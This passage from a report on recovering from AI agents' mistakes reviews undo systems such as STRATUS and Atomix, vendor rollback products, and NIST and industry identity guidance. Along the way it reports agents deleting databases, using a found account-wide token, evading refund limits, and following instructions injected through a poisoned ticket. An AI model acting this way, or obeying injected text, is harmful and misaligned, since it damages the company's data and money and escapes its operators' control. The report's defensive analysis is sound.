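In tests with GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 simulated failures from the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with six for the next best agent. When limited to one attempt at each problem, it repaired two. When it could retry but not undo the changes from its previous attempt, it repaired three. Adding the ability to undo raised that from three to nine, which is a large improvement, although 13 problems is a small sample.

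STRATUS took 812 seconds on average and cost 88 cents, while the next best agent took 223 seconds and cost 21 cents. Undo doesn't seem to be the reason STRATUS was slower and more expensive, because retrying without it took even longer, at about 1,220 seconds, and cost 93 cents.

The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS repaired nine of 18 failures (50%), while the benchmark's own agent repaired about 9%. In eight ITBench problems, however, STRATUS relied on restarting the failing component, which made the simulated fault disappear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a restart might not fix a real fault.

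The severity score also wouldn't catch the mistake with the 400 customers. Putting people on the wrong plan doesn't trigger an alert or harm a machine, so STRATUS would keep the change. A company would need its own measure, such as the number of customers whose price has changed since yesterday. STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time and has no other way to handle simultaneous edits, so it couldn't reconcile the 50 records that staff had also edited.

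### Atomix

A saga compensates for a refund after the customer has received it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, instead hold such actions back until the rest of the task has succeeded. Every tool call passes through an *adapter*, a small piece of code that labels the call and handles it in one of three ways:

- If the action is reversible, such as changing a database record, Atomix runs it immediately and keeps a compensating action ready.
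- If Atomix can postpone the action without anyone outside noticing, such as writing a local file, it saves the action for later.
- If the action is irreversible, such as sending an email or transferring money, Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is in a queue.

When the agent has made all its calls, Atomix closes the list. It then checks that all earlier work on the same records has finished and that nobody has changed anything the agent relied on. If both are true, it *commits*, which means it releases the held actions and accepts the others as final. Otherwise it discards the held actions and compensates for the rest.

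In Alice's case, Atomix would mark the charge as refunded, hold the payment and try to enter the refund in the accounts. When that entry failed, it would drop the payment and mark the charge as paid again, so the refund would never appear on the customer's card statement.

The researchers tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. A result counted as clean if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished repairs. In a separate test, they interrupted tasks in five ways and counted the emails that should not have been sent.

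| Method | Clean tasks | Emails sent in error |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 17 of 30 | 0 of 500 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating the work | 16 of 30 | 200 of 500 |
| Saga | 2 of 30 | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 0 of 30 | 500 of 500 |

Atomix completed no more tasks than restoring a saved state and repeating the work, but unlike that method, it sent no emails in error. Two other methods also sent none in error, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own simplified versions of all the competing methods, so products based on the same ideas might do better.

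The extra computing time is 7.7 microseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes at least 50 milliseconds. However, a held action has to wait until the whole task finishes, and an agent that hangs can delay others that need the same records.

Atomix relies on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails, 300 of 500 went out in error. It also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid changes, and it committed none after the researchers added their own check. If Atomix has to release two held actions and the second keeps failing, it can't take back the first, so it stops and records which one went out. The prototype runs as a single process on one computer, and the researchers leave a version for several machines to future work.

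### What defeats undo

These systems are best at undoing a task that visibly fails. The agent that moved 400 customers to the wrong plan received no error message, and its task would have committed two hours before anyone noticed. When a task commits, CoAgent deletes the data it saved for undoing it. A company that wants to reverse mistakes it discovers later has to keep the journal long after the task ends.

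By then, other systems may have acted on the bad data. The payment provider may have charged customers the higher price, and a sales system may have copied their new plans. Correcting the billing database doesn't reverse those charges or fix the copied plans, just as restoring PocketOS's old database didn't stop Stripe from billing customers who were missing from it. The company has to find and repair the error in each system.

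Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also leave its memory out of date. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, while the outside world is only partly reversible. If the company restores the agent to a moment before it paid a refund, the agent may pay again. In tests for *ACRFence* (2026), an agent repeated an earlier action in all 10 trials in which the researchers restored it, and in none of the 10 in which they didn't. An employee could exploit this by restoring an agent to just after it received an approval and then giving it a different job. The proposed defence is to log irreversible actions outside the restored state and prevent used approvals from being used again.

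Sometimes the inverse operation doesn't exist or fails. When Mohammadi and colleagues left out compensating actions, 35 of 200 trials ended with effects that Atomix couldn't remove, although it did raise an alert. Another system, Planarian, snapshots local data and records a compensating action for each change elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian still depends on those actions existing and succeeding. Letting the agent improvise a compensating action would be unwise. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents that operate software through its screens rarely tried to recover from mistakes on their own and weren't good at it.

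Concurrent edits are hard to handle even when every editor is an agent. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same orders, some to cancel them and others to change their addresses. Locking an order only during each call allowed about five conflicts per run, because an agent could plan from information that another agent then changed. Atomix allowed none, but it controls only calls that pass through its adapters, so it wouldn't detect a clerk editing the order directly in the billing system. Version numbers in the database also cover edits like the clerk's.

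Finally, the agent may be able to delete the recovery data. GoEX's local copies, STRATUS's backup volume and OpenDev's log are all stored as files, and an agent with permission to delete them could do so by accident while freeing up disk space. The recovery data therefore needs the same protection as backups and audit records, and should be kept in a separate account where the agent has no rights.

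The undo program is a risk too, because it needs permission to change every record the agent could change. Anyone who can start it can reverse legitimate work, for example by restoring refund rights that Alice's manager had just taken away from an employee. A person should therefore approve any large undo after seeing a list of the records it would change.

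## Rubrik Agent Rewind and other recovery products

Backup companies now sell products that they say can undo an agent's mistakes. These companies already keep copies of their customers' data, so they mainly had to add a way to find out what an agent changed and which copy would repair it. Rubrik, known for helping companies recover from ransomware, announced Agent Rewind in August 2025. Cohesity, Commvault and Druva have since announced their own products.

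### How Agent Rewind finds the right backup

Agent Rewind records an agent's actions, traces each one to the prompt behind it, and lets an administrator restore the affected data to what Rubrik's *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025) calls "a safe and recent recovery point". A Rubrik brief from the same month says the record includes the agent's first inputs, snapshots of its memory, and its tool calls with their inputs and outputs.

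Agent Rewind is now part of Rubrik Agent Cloud, which sits between a company's applications, its agents and the models they run on. According to Rubrik (2026), a company's own agents connect through a gateway, and agents from Microsoft's Copilot Studio connect through Copilot Studio itself. If Alice's agent deletes the customer database, an administrator finds the deletion in Agent Cloud, the software matches it with an earlier healthy snapshot, and Rubrik restores the database from that snapshot.

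The snapshot comes from Rubrik Security Cloud, which Rubrik (2025) describes as a separate, complementary platform. The customer therefore needs both products in place before the mistake. With only Agent Cloud, it can see what the agent deleted but has no copy to restore. A customer that has just Security Cloud can restore the data but must work out what the agent changed. Agent Rewind would have helped PocketOS only if Rubrik had already been backing up its database on Railway.

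Rubrik's descriptions of the product's precision don't quite agree. The August 2025 brief says it undoes only the agent's own changes. Neither the brief nor the two posts on Agent Rewind explain how the software can do this from a snapshot, or what happens if an employee has since edited the same record. A March 2026 brief from Rubrik goes further and promises rollback "without any downtime or data loss". That can't be true in general, because a snapshot lacks any changes made after it.

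Companies can now buy the product. Techzine's *Rubrik launches Agent Cloud for secure deployment of AI agents* reported limited early access in October 2025, and Rubrik announced general availability on 18 February 2026. Some Agent Cloud features were still unavailable as of the March brief, which does not list them. In June, a version for Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork became generally available, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rubrik turns its platform into an AI agent and ships Agent Cloud* (2026).

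### What the other products cover

Commvault makes the broadest claim for its product, AgentRecover. It looks for a company's agents, maps the tools and data they use, and can "roll everything back", a Commvault executive said in *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery* (Kovar, 2026). In November 2026, Commvault added support for agents on Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It plans to add support for Google's agents.

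Cohesity Agent Resilience is at an earlier stage. Help Net Security's *Cohesity adds recovery capabilities for AI agents and the data they manage* (2026) reported in September that only selected customers could use it and that it worked only with Amazon Bedrock. Cohesity aimed for general release by the end of the year.

Snowflake, a data platform, protects only the data that customers keep with it. Its backups are more limited than the other products, but Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) is more specific about how the backups work.

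| Product | What the vendor says it restores | Protection of the copies | Later edits by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrik Agent Rewind | Databases, files, settings and code | Snapshots that nobody can alter | Claims to leave them alone |
| Commvault AgentRecover | Supported agents and the data and systems they changed | Cloud settings stored on Commvault's own servers | Claims to focus on what the agent changed |
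| Cohesity Agent Resilience | Agents' memory and settings, databases and files | Backups that nobody can alter | The announcement doesn't discuss them |
| Snowflake backups | Data in Snowflake | Backups that even the account administrator can't alter or delete | The post doesn't discuss them |

Some products restore the agent itself rather than repairing the damage it caused. Druva's product, for example, can restore a deleted or altered Copilot Studio agent without resetting other agents, according to Help Net Security's *Druva helps restore AI agents without rolling back entire environments* (2026). This is useful after an attacker has changed the agent's settings, but it would not reverse any refunds the agent had issued. Cohesity's copies of an agent's memory would help if the attacker had left an instruction there.

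Agents' own undo features cover less. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes one that tracks only changes an agent makes through three file-editing tools, so it can't restore a customer database. A company using the agent still needs to back up that database.

### Keeping the copies away from the agent

Snowflake's protection is the strongest in the table because it holds even if an agent obtains the highest rights in the account. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted a backup of this kind, even with the account-wide token it found.

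Rubrik protects code partly by keeping snapshots of GitHub and Azure DevOps repositories outside the development environment, as Techzine's *Rubrik introduces AI agent and security layer for Claude Code* reports. The snapshots remain if an agent deletes every branch of the code. Commvault's Cloud Rewind, which records how a customer's cloud services are set up, stores its data on its own servers, according to Commvault's *Cloud Rewind Overview*.

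Vendors are also giving agents access to recovery systems. Rubrik now has an MCP server that lets customers' agents use "any available capability" of Security Cloud, according to ITWeb's *Rubrik brings agentic AI to cyber recovery with launch of Rubrik MCP* (2026). Russo's *Rubrik opens security tools to AI agents* adds that this depends on the permissions the customer sets. An agent that investigates failed backups may need such access, but the agent that issues refunds should have none. Even if existing backups can't be altered, an agent that switched off the backup schedule would leave the company without new ones.

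### Edits that people made afterwards

*AI Resilience Part 5*, from another backup company, HYCU, gives an example of why restoring one record may not be enough. An agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity in Salesforce. The quarterly forecast recalculates, and a workflow in Jira, a project-tracking program, moves staff to other work. The sales team finds the mistake an hour later, but by then the salesperson has added notes from an important meeting. Restoring the old record could erase those notes, and correcting only the opportunity could leave the forecast and staffing plan wrong.

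HYCU argues that a company should first decide what should be true now, then change the current state to match. This is a better goal than restoring an earlier state, but HYCU's argument doesn't show that its software can achieve it.

Rubrik offers one practical way to separate an agent's changes from people's. Its product for Microsoft 365 settings can undo everything a particular account did, according to Help Net Security's *Rubrik Configuration Resilience rolls back unauthorized Microsoft 365 changes* (2026). This works well if the agent has its own account. If the agent used Alice's login, the same command would also reverse the settings she changed herself.

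### One change in three systems

Suppose Alice's company stores amounts in dollars and asks a coding agent to switch to cents. At 10:00 the agent multiplies every amount in the customer database by 100. At 10:05 it changes the billing code in the company's repository to read amounts as cents. At 10:10 it changes the refund limit in the cloud configuration from 100 to 10,000, which still means $100. At 14:00 staff find that the agent converted some amounts twice, and the company decides to go back to dollars.

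If a separate tool restores each system, one restore may finish while another fails. The table shows what would happen to a refund of a $40 charge that the agent had converted correctly.

| Amount in database | Code reads it as | Refund limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (restored) | Cents | 10,000 | Customer receives $0.40 |
| 4,000 | Dollars (restored) | 10,000 | Customer receives $4,000 |
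| 4,000 | Dollars (restored) | 100 (restored) | Billing system refuses the refund |
| 40 (restored) | Dollars (restored) | 10,000 | Customer receives $40, but the limit is now $10,000 |
| 40 (restored) | Dollars (restored) | 100 (restored) | Customer receives $40, and the limit is $100 |

Every tool could report success in the first four rows. The fourth might go unnoticed for months, because ordinary refunds work.

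Restoring all three systems can also fail if the copies come from different times. Suppose the latest copies from before 10:10 are a database backup from 09:30, a repository snapshot from 10:07 and a configuration snapshot from 02:00. The repository snapshot already contains the code for cents, so the customer receives $0.40 again. If staff replaced the database password at 08:00, the configuration snapshot also contains a password that no longer works.

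The company can avoid the first problem by recording the versions of the database, code and configuration under one task number before the agent starts. To recover, it should stop the billing service, restore all three recorded versions and test a refund before restarting the service. Commvault's Recovery Studio automates this kind of ordered restoration across data, identities and infrastructure. Rubrik was testing a similar product for cloud applications with selected customers in June 2026. Restoring systems in the right order doesn't ensure that their versions match, so a customer should ask the vendor how the software selects them.

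Commvault has documented products for the other two systems as well as the database. Cloud Rewind covers configurations on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and Commvault's *Newsletter for New Features 11.42* describes backups of GitHub and Azure DevOps. A company would still have to test whether AgentRecover can restore all three systems to one consistent state.

Preserving later edits causes a further problem. A $25 charge staff entered at noon is stored as 2,500. Selective undo would not change it, because the agent never touched it, and the restored code would read it as $2,500. By 14:00 it is probably better to keep the switch to cents and correct only the amounts the agent converted twice.

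### How long, and how much data

Companies set two targets for restoration. The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest a restoration may take. The *recovery point objective* (RPO) is the longest period of recent changes the company is willing to lose. With an RTO of four hours and an RPO of one hour, the company must restore its systems within four hours and may lose at most the last hour of changes before the failure.

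Hourly backups usually meet a one-hour RPO when a disk fails, because people notice at once. An agent's mistake can go unnoticed while staff keep working. If the company then restores a whole snapshot, the loss is:

**time from the mistake to its discovery + age of the last good copy when the mistake happened**

In the example, the agent changed the database at 10:00, staff noticed at 14:00 and the last good copy was from 09:30. Restoring that copy would lose four and a half hours of changes. Backing up every minute would only cut the loss to about four hours, so noticing the mistake sooner would help much more. The company also has to keep copies for longer than a mistake might go unnoticed, or it may have no good copy left.

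The RTO also needs a clear starting point. An agent's mistake may not cause an outage, but customers can receive wrong refunds from the first bad change, so the company should measure recovery time from that change as well as from discovery. Rubrik (2026) says restoring Salesforce data now takes minutes instead of days. Even if that is true, working out which records are wrong may take far longer than restoring them.

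Commvault expects large companies to carry out 20 to 40 recoveries a year, compared with one or two a few years ago, according to El Español's *La inteligencia artificial cambia la unidad básica de recuperación tecnológica* (2026). Recovery currently takes 28 days, according to the same report. Twenty recoveries of that length would take 560 days, so most would have to be much shorter. Commvault expects many of the additional recoveries to be small. It sells recovery software, so its forecast warrants the same caution as other vendors' figures.

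### The evidence so far

Rubrik's announcements and the press coverage of them report no independent test of Agent Rewind and no customer who used it to recover from an agent's mistake. The same is true of the material on the Cohesity, Commvault and Snowflake products.

The customer quotes are weaker evidence than they look. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) quotes a security chief who called Agent Rewind "the answer I've been waiting for", but Rubrik was still taking names for a waiting list. A backup specialist whom Rubrik quoted in September 2026 praised Rubrik's AI for explaining why backups had failed, which is useful but isn't an example of recovery. Kovar quotes a reseller who likes AgentRecover, but the reseller works with Commvault and said he hadn't heard customers talk much about the problem.

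Rubrik's launch post also uses the Replit deletion as a warning and says nobody discovered the damage until it was too late. But Jason Lemkin recovered his data with Replit's own rollback. The case supports having a way to undo an agent's changes, but it doesn't show that a company needs a separate product.

### A drill for agent damage

A company considering one of these products should test it on copies of its own systems. Rubrik sells guided simulations of recovery from ransomware and malware. A drill for undoing an agent's changes has to be different, because the systems keep running, the agent's credentials are valid and its changes are mixed with legitimate work.

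For the switch to cents, a script could make the agent's changes in all three test systems, including 400 wrong amounts, while staff make 50 edits to the same records. The company knows every change in advance, so it can count the errors afterwards. If the product corrects 390 amounts but erases 30 of the staff's edits, the company can judge whether that is better than repairing the records by hand. Some of the script's changes should bypass the vendor's gateway to test whether the product finds them.

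The team should record when someone noticed the problem, when the agent lost access, when staff had a full list of the damage and when refunds worked again. It can compare the time taken to restore refunds with the RTO, and the age of the lost data with the RPO. To check that the three systems are consistent, the team should refund a $40 charge and then try a $150 refund, which the billing system should reject.

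During the drill, someone should also use the agent's credentials to try to delete the backups and stop the next backup from running. Finally, the team should restart the agent and check that it doesn't repeat the switch to cents on the restored database.

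## NIST's design tenets and other official guidance

The US standards institute, NIST, is preparing guidance on how companies should identify AI agents and control their access. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which is responsible for the work, builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. So far NIST has published questions, a list of bad practices and ten design tenets, but no example system for agents. Industry groups and security agencies have issued their own advice, and they agree on most of the basics. But the people who answered NIST's questions disagree about whether agents need a new kind of identity.

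### From the concept paper to a practice guide

On 5 February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how AI agents differ from other software agents, what information should identify them, and which standards might have to change.

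About 650 people and organisations replied by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project.

NIST used those comments in its 27 August post on bad practices, which named five: sharing credentials, using keys that last for months or years, granting broad access, running agents under a person's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. It described most of these as old problems that agents make worse. The post also warned about an MCP feature called *elicitation*, which lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. If the support agent used elicitation to ask Alice for her password, she might type it in,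 and the agent could then impersonate her. MCP's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information.

The ten tenets followed on 27 October. NIST now calls AI "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use that term.

The project is due to end with a practice guide containing example designs, build details and lessons from NIST's laboratory. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's home page, invites comments on a rolling basis. A company buying an identity product now can compare it with NIST's principles, but NIST has not yet published a tested design that the company could copy.

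### The tenets applied to the support agent

Booth and colleagues wrote *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) for both businesses and consumers. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets by theme instead of listing them, so the rows below don't match NIST's ten one to one.

| Requirement | What it means for the support agent |
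|---|---|
| The agent is accountable as an identity in its own right | The company's directory has an entry for this agent |
| Its identity is distinct from the people and systems it works for | It never uses Alice's password or a shared service account |
| Investigators can trace it to whoever launched it | The record of refund 7734 leads back to Alice |
| Its access is minimal | It can read one customer's March invoices and refund charge 1182 |
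| Its access is temporary | Its permission to refund ends when the ticket closes |
| The company can revoke its access | Alice's manager can stop it partway through a batch |
| People take part when the stakes rise | A $40 refund goes through, but a $90 refund waits for Alice |
| Its permissions are separate from its decisions | It can decide to try a $400 refund, but code it can't change refuses the call |
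| Its actions go into a tamper-evident record | It can't alter the entry for a wrong refund |

Some of these are harder to apply than they look. When Alice gives the agent a ticket, the work is easy to trace back to her. But a timer starts the agent when it sorts the queue overnight, and tracing the work back to a timer doesn't show who is responsible. The company has to name a person responsible for scheduled work, as Microsoft does with its sponsors.

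The company also has to decide which actions are high stakes. It would be better to require approval based on how hard an action is to reverse, and to use amounts only for payments. The size of a refund is easy to measure, but it misses actions that involve no payment and can't be undone, such as emailing one customer's invoice to another.

Biometric Update also mentions *deterministic* access decisions, where the same request always gets the same answer under the same rules. Progent's checks appear to meet this requirement, while Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, does not. NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", so a company shouldn't rely on a well-behaved model as its only protection.

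NIST intends companies to use the tenets together. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions in combination. Suppose a poisoned ticket tells the support agent to refund every invoice on the account:

- Delegation tells the billing system that the agent is acting for Alice. Without it, the system can't apply the limits on what she may do.
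- Least privilege reduces the agent's access to one charge. Without it, every refund on the account is a permitted action.
- Separate policy stops the text in the ticket from changing the rules. Without it, the agent could read the instruction and widen its own permissions.
- Deterministic decisions stop the attacker from rewording the request until it succeeds. Without them, one attempt in 50 might get through.

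Companies are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, where it runs, and the data and tools it can use. This is sensible because an agent that only suggests ticket labels doesn't need the same controls as one that pays refunds. But it also lets a company claim to follow the tenets while skipping the expensive ones. Until the practice guide appears, an auditor has little to check that claim against.

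### Where existing standards fall short

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update doesn't report which tenets they fall short of, but NIST had already identified several weak areas in its August post.

Agents that belong to consumers pose the greatest difficulty. Suppose the customer who was charged twice sends his own agent to ask for the refund. Alice's company doesn't control that agent's identity, and if the customer has given it his password, the company may not be able to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

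NIST says there may also be no standards for deciding when an agent should ask a person for approval, or for avoiding approval fatigue. It points to practices that AI companies are trying, such as having the user approve a "flight plan" for the agent's actions.

Narrowing an agent's authority as it passes work along partly depends on Transaction Tokens, which are still a draft. Work on separating policy from the agent is further along. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, gives applications a common way to request an access decision from an outside program. The billing system could send that program the agent's name, Alice's name, the action and the charge, and receive a decision. Alice's company could then keep one set of rules for all its applications, if the makers of those applications support AuthZEN.

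NIST also says the industry hasn't agreed on how to deploy agents. Agents in the cloud can use security features built into the hardware, but NIST expects many to stay on people's own computers. It recommends a secured harness or a sandbox for those. Either might have kept the PocketOS agent from reading a file unrelated to its job.

### The missing tenet on recovery

Biometric Update's summary of the tenets doesn't cover backups, rollback or compensating actions. Revoking an agent's access stops further damage, and a tamper-evident record shows what to repair, but a company could meet every requirement in the summary and still have no copy of a deleted database. The omission is understandable in a project about identity, but NIST warned in August that agents with broad access might delete entire datasets or codebases. The practice guide should at least require that an agent's credentials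 not let it delete the backups.

Other NIST documents fill part of this gap. NIST's October incident practices have five stages, which The National Law Review lists as Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report. The practices can also apply to companies that only use agents, and the advice on preparation suits a support desk quite well. It includes building ways to stop an agent quickly, holding drills, and expecting agents to find and exploit mistakes in how systems are set up. Leaders should let work start or resume only once they are satisfied with the precautions.

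The definitions in that document fit a support desk less well. Its examples of a "control incident" include unauthorised financial transactions, so the term would probably cover a support agent that evades its refund limit on its own initiative. But the practices exclude prompt injection, so they would not cover the same refunds if malicious instructions in a ticket had caused them. The company has to recover the money whatever the cause, so its recovery plan should start when it discovers the damage.

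NIST's planned *control overlays* for AI agents could eventually add guidance on recovery. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to one kind of system. The catalogue already covers backup and recovery for computer systems in general. NIST plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but Attribit ID reported that it had published neither as of March 2026. These overlays would be the natural place to specify how long a company should keep backup copies, which matters because an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for weeks.

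Two other NIST efforts do little for recovery. IR 8587, which was still a draft when NIST cited it in August, gives advice on managing tokens. Following that advice could reduce the number of stolen tokens, but it wouldn't restore what someone deletes with one. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST began in February 2026, encourages industry to develop standards and open protocols for agents, but it doesn't give companies a set of controls to adopt.

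### How the other guidance compares

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that ordinary identity management assumes long-lived human accounts, but an agent may exist briefly, update itself and work for many users at once. The Coalition therefore proposes a short-lived identity tied to facts that a system can verify, such as a digital signature on the agent's current code and model. It recommends that the system check both the identity and those facts every time the agent does something critical.

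NIST's August post instead ties the agent's identity to the user or system that operates it. Suppose someone secretly alters the support agent's code. The agent still works for Alice, so a check on the operator alone finds nothing wrong. Under the Coalition's proposal, the signature no longer matches and the billing system can refuse the next refund. However, legitimate updates also change the signature, so the company has to approve each new version before the agent can continue. A company that rents its model from a supplier may also have no way to verify the model itself and would have to trust the version number it receives. The two ideas work well together because they establish both who is responsible for the agent and whether it is still the program the company approved.

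The OpenID Foundation's contribution is mostly about what current standards can and can't do. An October 2025 white paper by South and colleagues found that existing methods handle simple cases, such as one agent working within one company, but have more difficulty with agents that act very independently or pass authority to others. In its later reply to a separate NIST request, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of identity systems and what companies have put in place. It attributed many of the risks to poor management of trust, not to the format of tokens. For example, even with a better token, Alice's company would still need someone to decide which outside agents it should accept.

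The National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies also issued guidance on agentic AI in 2026. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorization company Permit.io, highlights the guidance's warnings about hidden chains of delegation and agents that start other agents. When several agents each make part of a decision and keep separate logs, investigators may be unable to tell what caused an action. Permit.io sells software for this problem, so it has a reason to stress this part of the advisory, but the Hugging Face investigation supports the warning.

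The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit group that catalogues software weaknesses, instead lists risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities. The list helps a team check whether it has overlooked a kind of attack, but NIST and the Coalition offer more guidance on how to design an access system.

| Guidance | Main contribution | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's design tenets | Principles for an agent's identity, access and records | Voluntary |
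| October incident practices | Preparing for and responding to agents that exceed their instructions | Voluntary |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Identity tied to the agent's code and model | Industry advice |
| OpenID Foundation | Limits of current standards and of trust between organisations | Industry advice |
| NSA and partner agencies | Warnings about delegation chains and scattered logs | Advisory |
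| OWASP Top 10 | A list of risks | Industry advice |

NIST, the Coalition and the OpenID Foundation all favour short-lived credentials and narrow access, and all want records that connect an agent's actions to the person it acted for. Their agreement helps a company choose what to do first, but it isn't independent confirmation, because many of the same companies and specialists take part in several of these groups.

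Parnes points out that the October practices, unlike the other guidance, leave out the identity layer, meaning the tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other systems. They recommend monitoring only the model, the harness, the machine and the network. He wants companies to learn how each agent identity normally behaves in those other systems and to set alerts for anything unusual. This may be the only monitoring a customer can do when a supplier hosts the agent, since the supplier keeps the transcript. His point is a good one, and the tenets published eleven days after the practices partly address it by requiring a record of each agent's actions.

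None of this guidance by itself binds a private company like Alice's. US federal agencies generally have to follow SP 800-53, so the overlays may matter more to agencies once NIST publishes them. But if a contract with a large customer required Alice's company to follow the tenets, the company could be liable for breaking them, which is another reason to want tenets precise enough to test.

### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

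NIST's respondents disagree about whether to adapt existing standards or write new ones. Biometric Update reports that Galluzzo thinks more of them favour adapting the existing ones.

Those who favor existing standards base their case partly on past failures. Companies gave agents permanent keys, shared accounts and far too much access, although OAuth and SPIFFE already offered better methods. On this view, a new standard would not help a company that ignores the current ones. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that agentic AI is an evolution and not a new paradigm, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The coalition wants new work to concentrate on what is unique to agents. Khoury and Cerda's *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* also supports the practical use of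 OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards.

The other argument for evolving existing standards is that changes to them are easier to adopt than replacements. Alice's agent can use a new kind of credential only if the ticket system, the billing system and the payment provider all accept it. Many business applications already support OAuth, so adding the agent's name or a refund limit to OAuth tokens is a smaller change than replacing the tokens. While companies waited for a replacement, they would keep using API keys.

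Those who want a new approach argue that agents break the assumptions behind existing identity systems. The Kantara Initiative, which works on digital identity standards, had planned to extend its existing list of identity risks to agents but found that it needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. An agent can exist for seconds or indefinitely, has no fixed location, and can be copied many times. Kantara also describes *identity drift*, in which an agent's abilities change while the level of trust placed in it stays the same. For example, the company may approve the support agent when it can only read tickets, then give it a better model and a refund tool without reviewing it again.

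Kantara's experience is good evidence that agents bring new risks, but these risks don't always require a new standard. The company could deal with drift by requiring a new approval whenever someone changes the agent's model or tools. The Coalition for Secure AI's signature would enforce that rule, and an existing token could carry it as one more claim.

A harder problem for existing standards is trust between organisations, which someone from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, raised in a comment on NIST's August post. When the payment provider accepts a token from Alice's company, it also relies on that company's administrators, its servers and the way it protects its signing keys, but the token contains no evidence about any of these. If the refund passes through agents at four companies, the last one depends on the security of all the others. Hushmesh wants a new architecture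 in which each party can verify those dependencies cryptographically. Extending OAuth with more names wouldn't achieve this, because a compromised company could sign false names as easily as true ones. Cryptography can't fully solve the trust problem either, because an administrator at Alice's company could still approve a fraudulent refund with a genuine key.

Another commenter was concerned that after a system grants it authority, an agent may switch tools, call another agent or find a different route to its goal. Each step can be valid on its own even if the overall result no longer matches what the user wanted. The password company 1Password similarly argues that authorization has to adapt as an agent's behaviour changes. Checking every action against a policy for the task, as Progent does, answers much of this objection without a new form of identity. Neither these checks nor a new credential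 would detect a harmful series of permitted steps.

The security company iProov objects that a valid login doesn't show that a person intended a particular action. Its chief technology officer, Dominic Forrest, told the Authenticate conference that a system can't determine from a passkey or password alone whether the person or the agent gave the approval. iProov has released open-source software that requires proof an agent can't supply, such as a live face. This is an improvement for high-stakes actions and would make it harder for the support agent to approve its own $90 refund, but it wouldn't make Alice read the request more carefully.

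SpruceID, which builds tools for digital credentials, offers a more practical proposal. In its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) and a related post, the company treats agents as a new class of actor and asks NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that carry specific permissions, much like Hardy's capabilities. SpruceID would benefit if its approach won, as Hushmesh and iProov would from theirs. Many supporters of evolving existing standards also sell products built on them, so the number of supporters isn't strong evidence that they are right.

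Extending existing standards makes more sense for an agent that works inside one company. Alice's company can already get tools to identify the agent, limit its refund and record both names, so it would gain little by waiting for a new standard. The case for something new is stronger when agents cross between organisations or belong to consumers, and NIST's laboratory could test it there. The laboratory could build two versions of the refund that passes through Alice's company and its payment provider, one using extended standards and one using a new design, then let attackers take over one of the agents. The better version would let the provider detect a request for more than $40 and let Alice's company stop the agents sooner.
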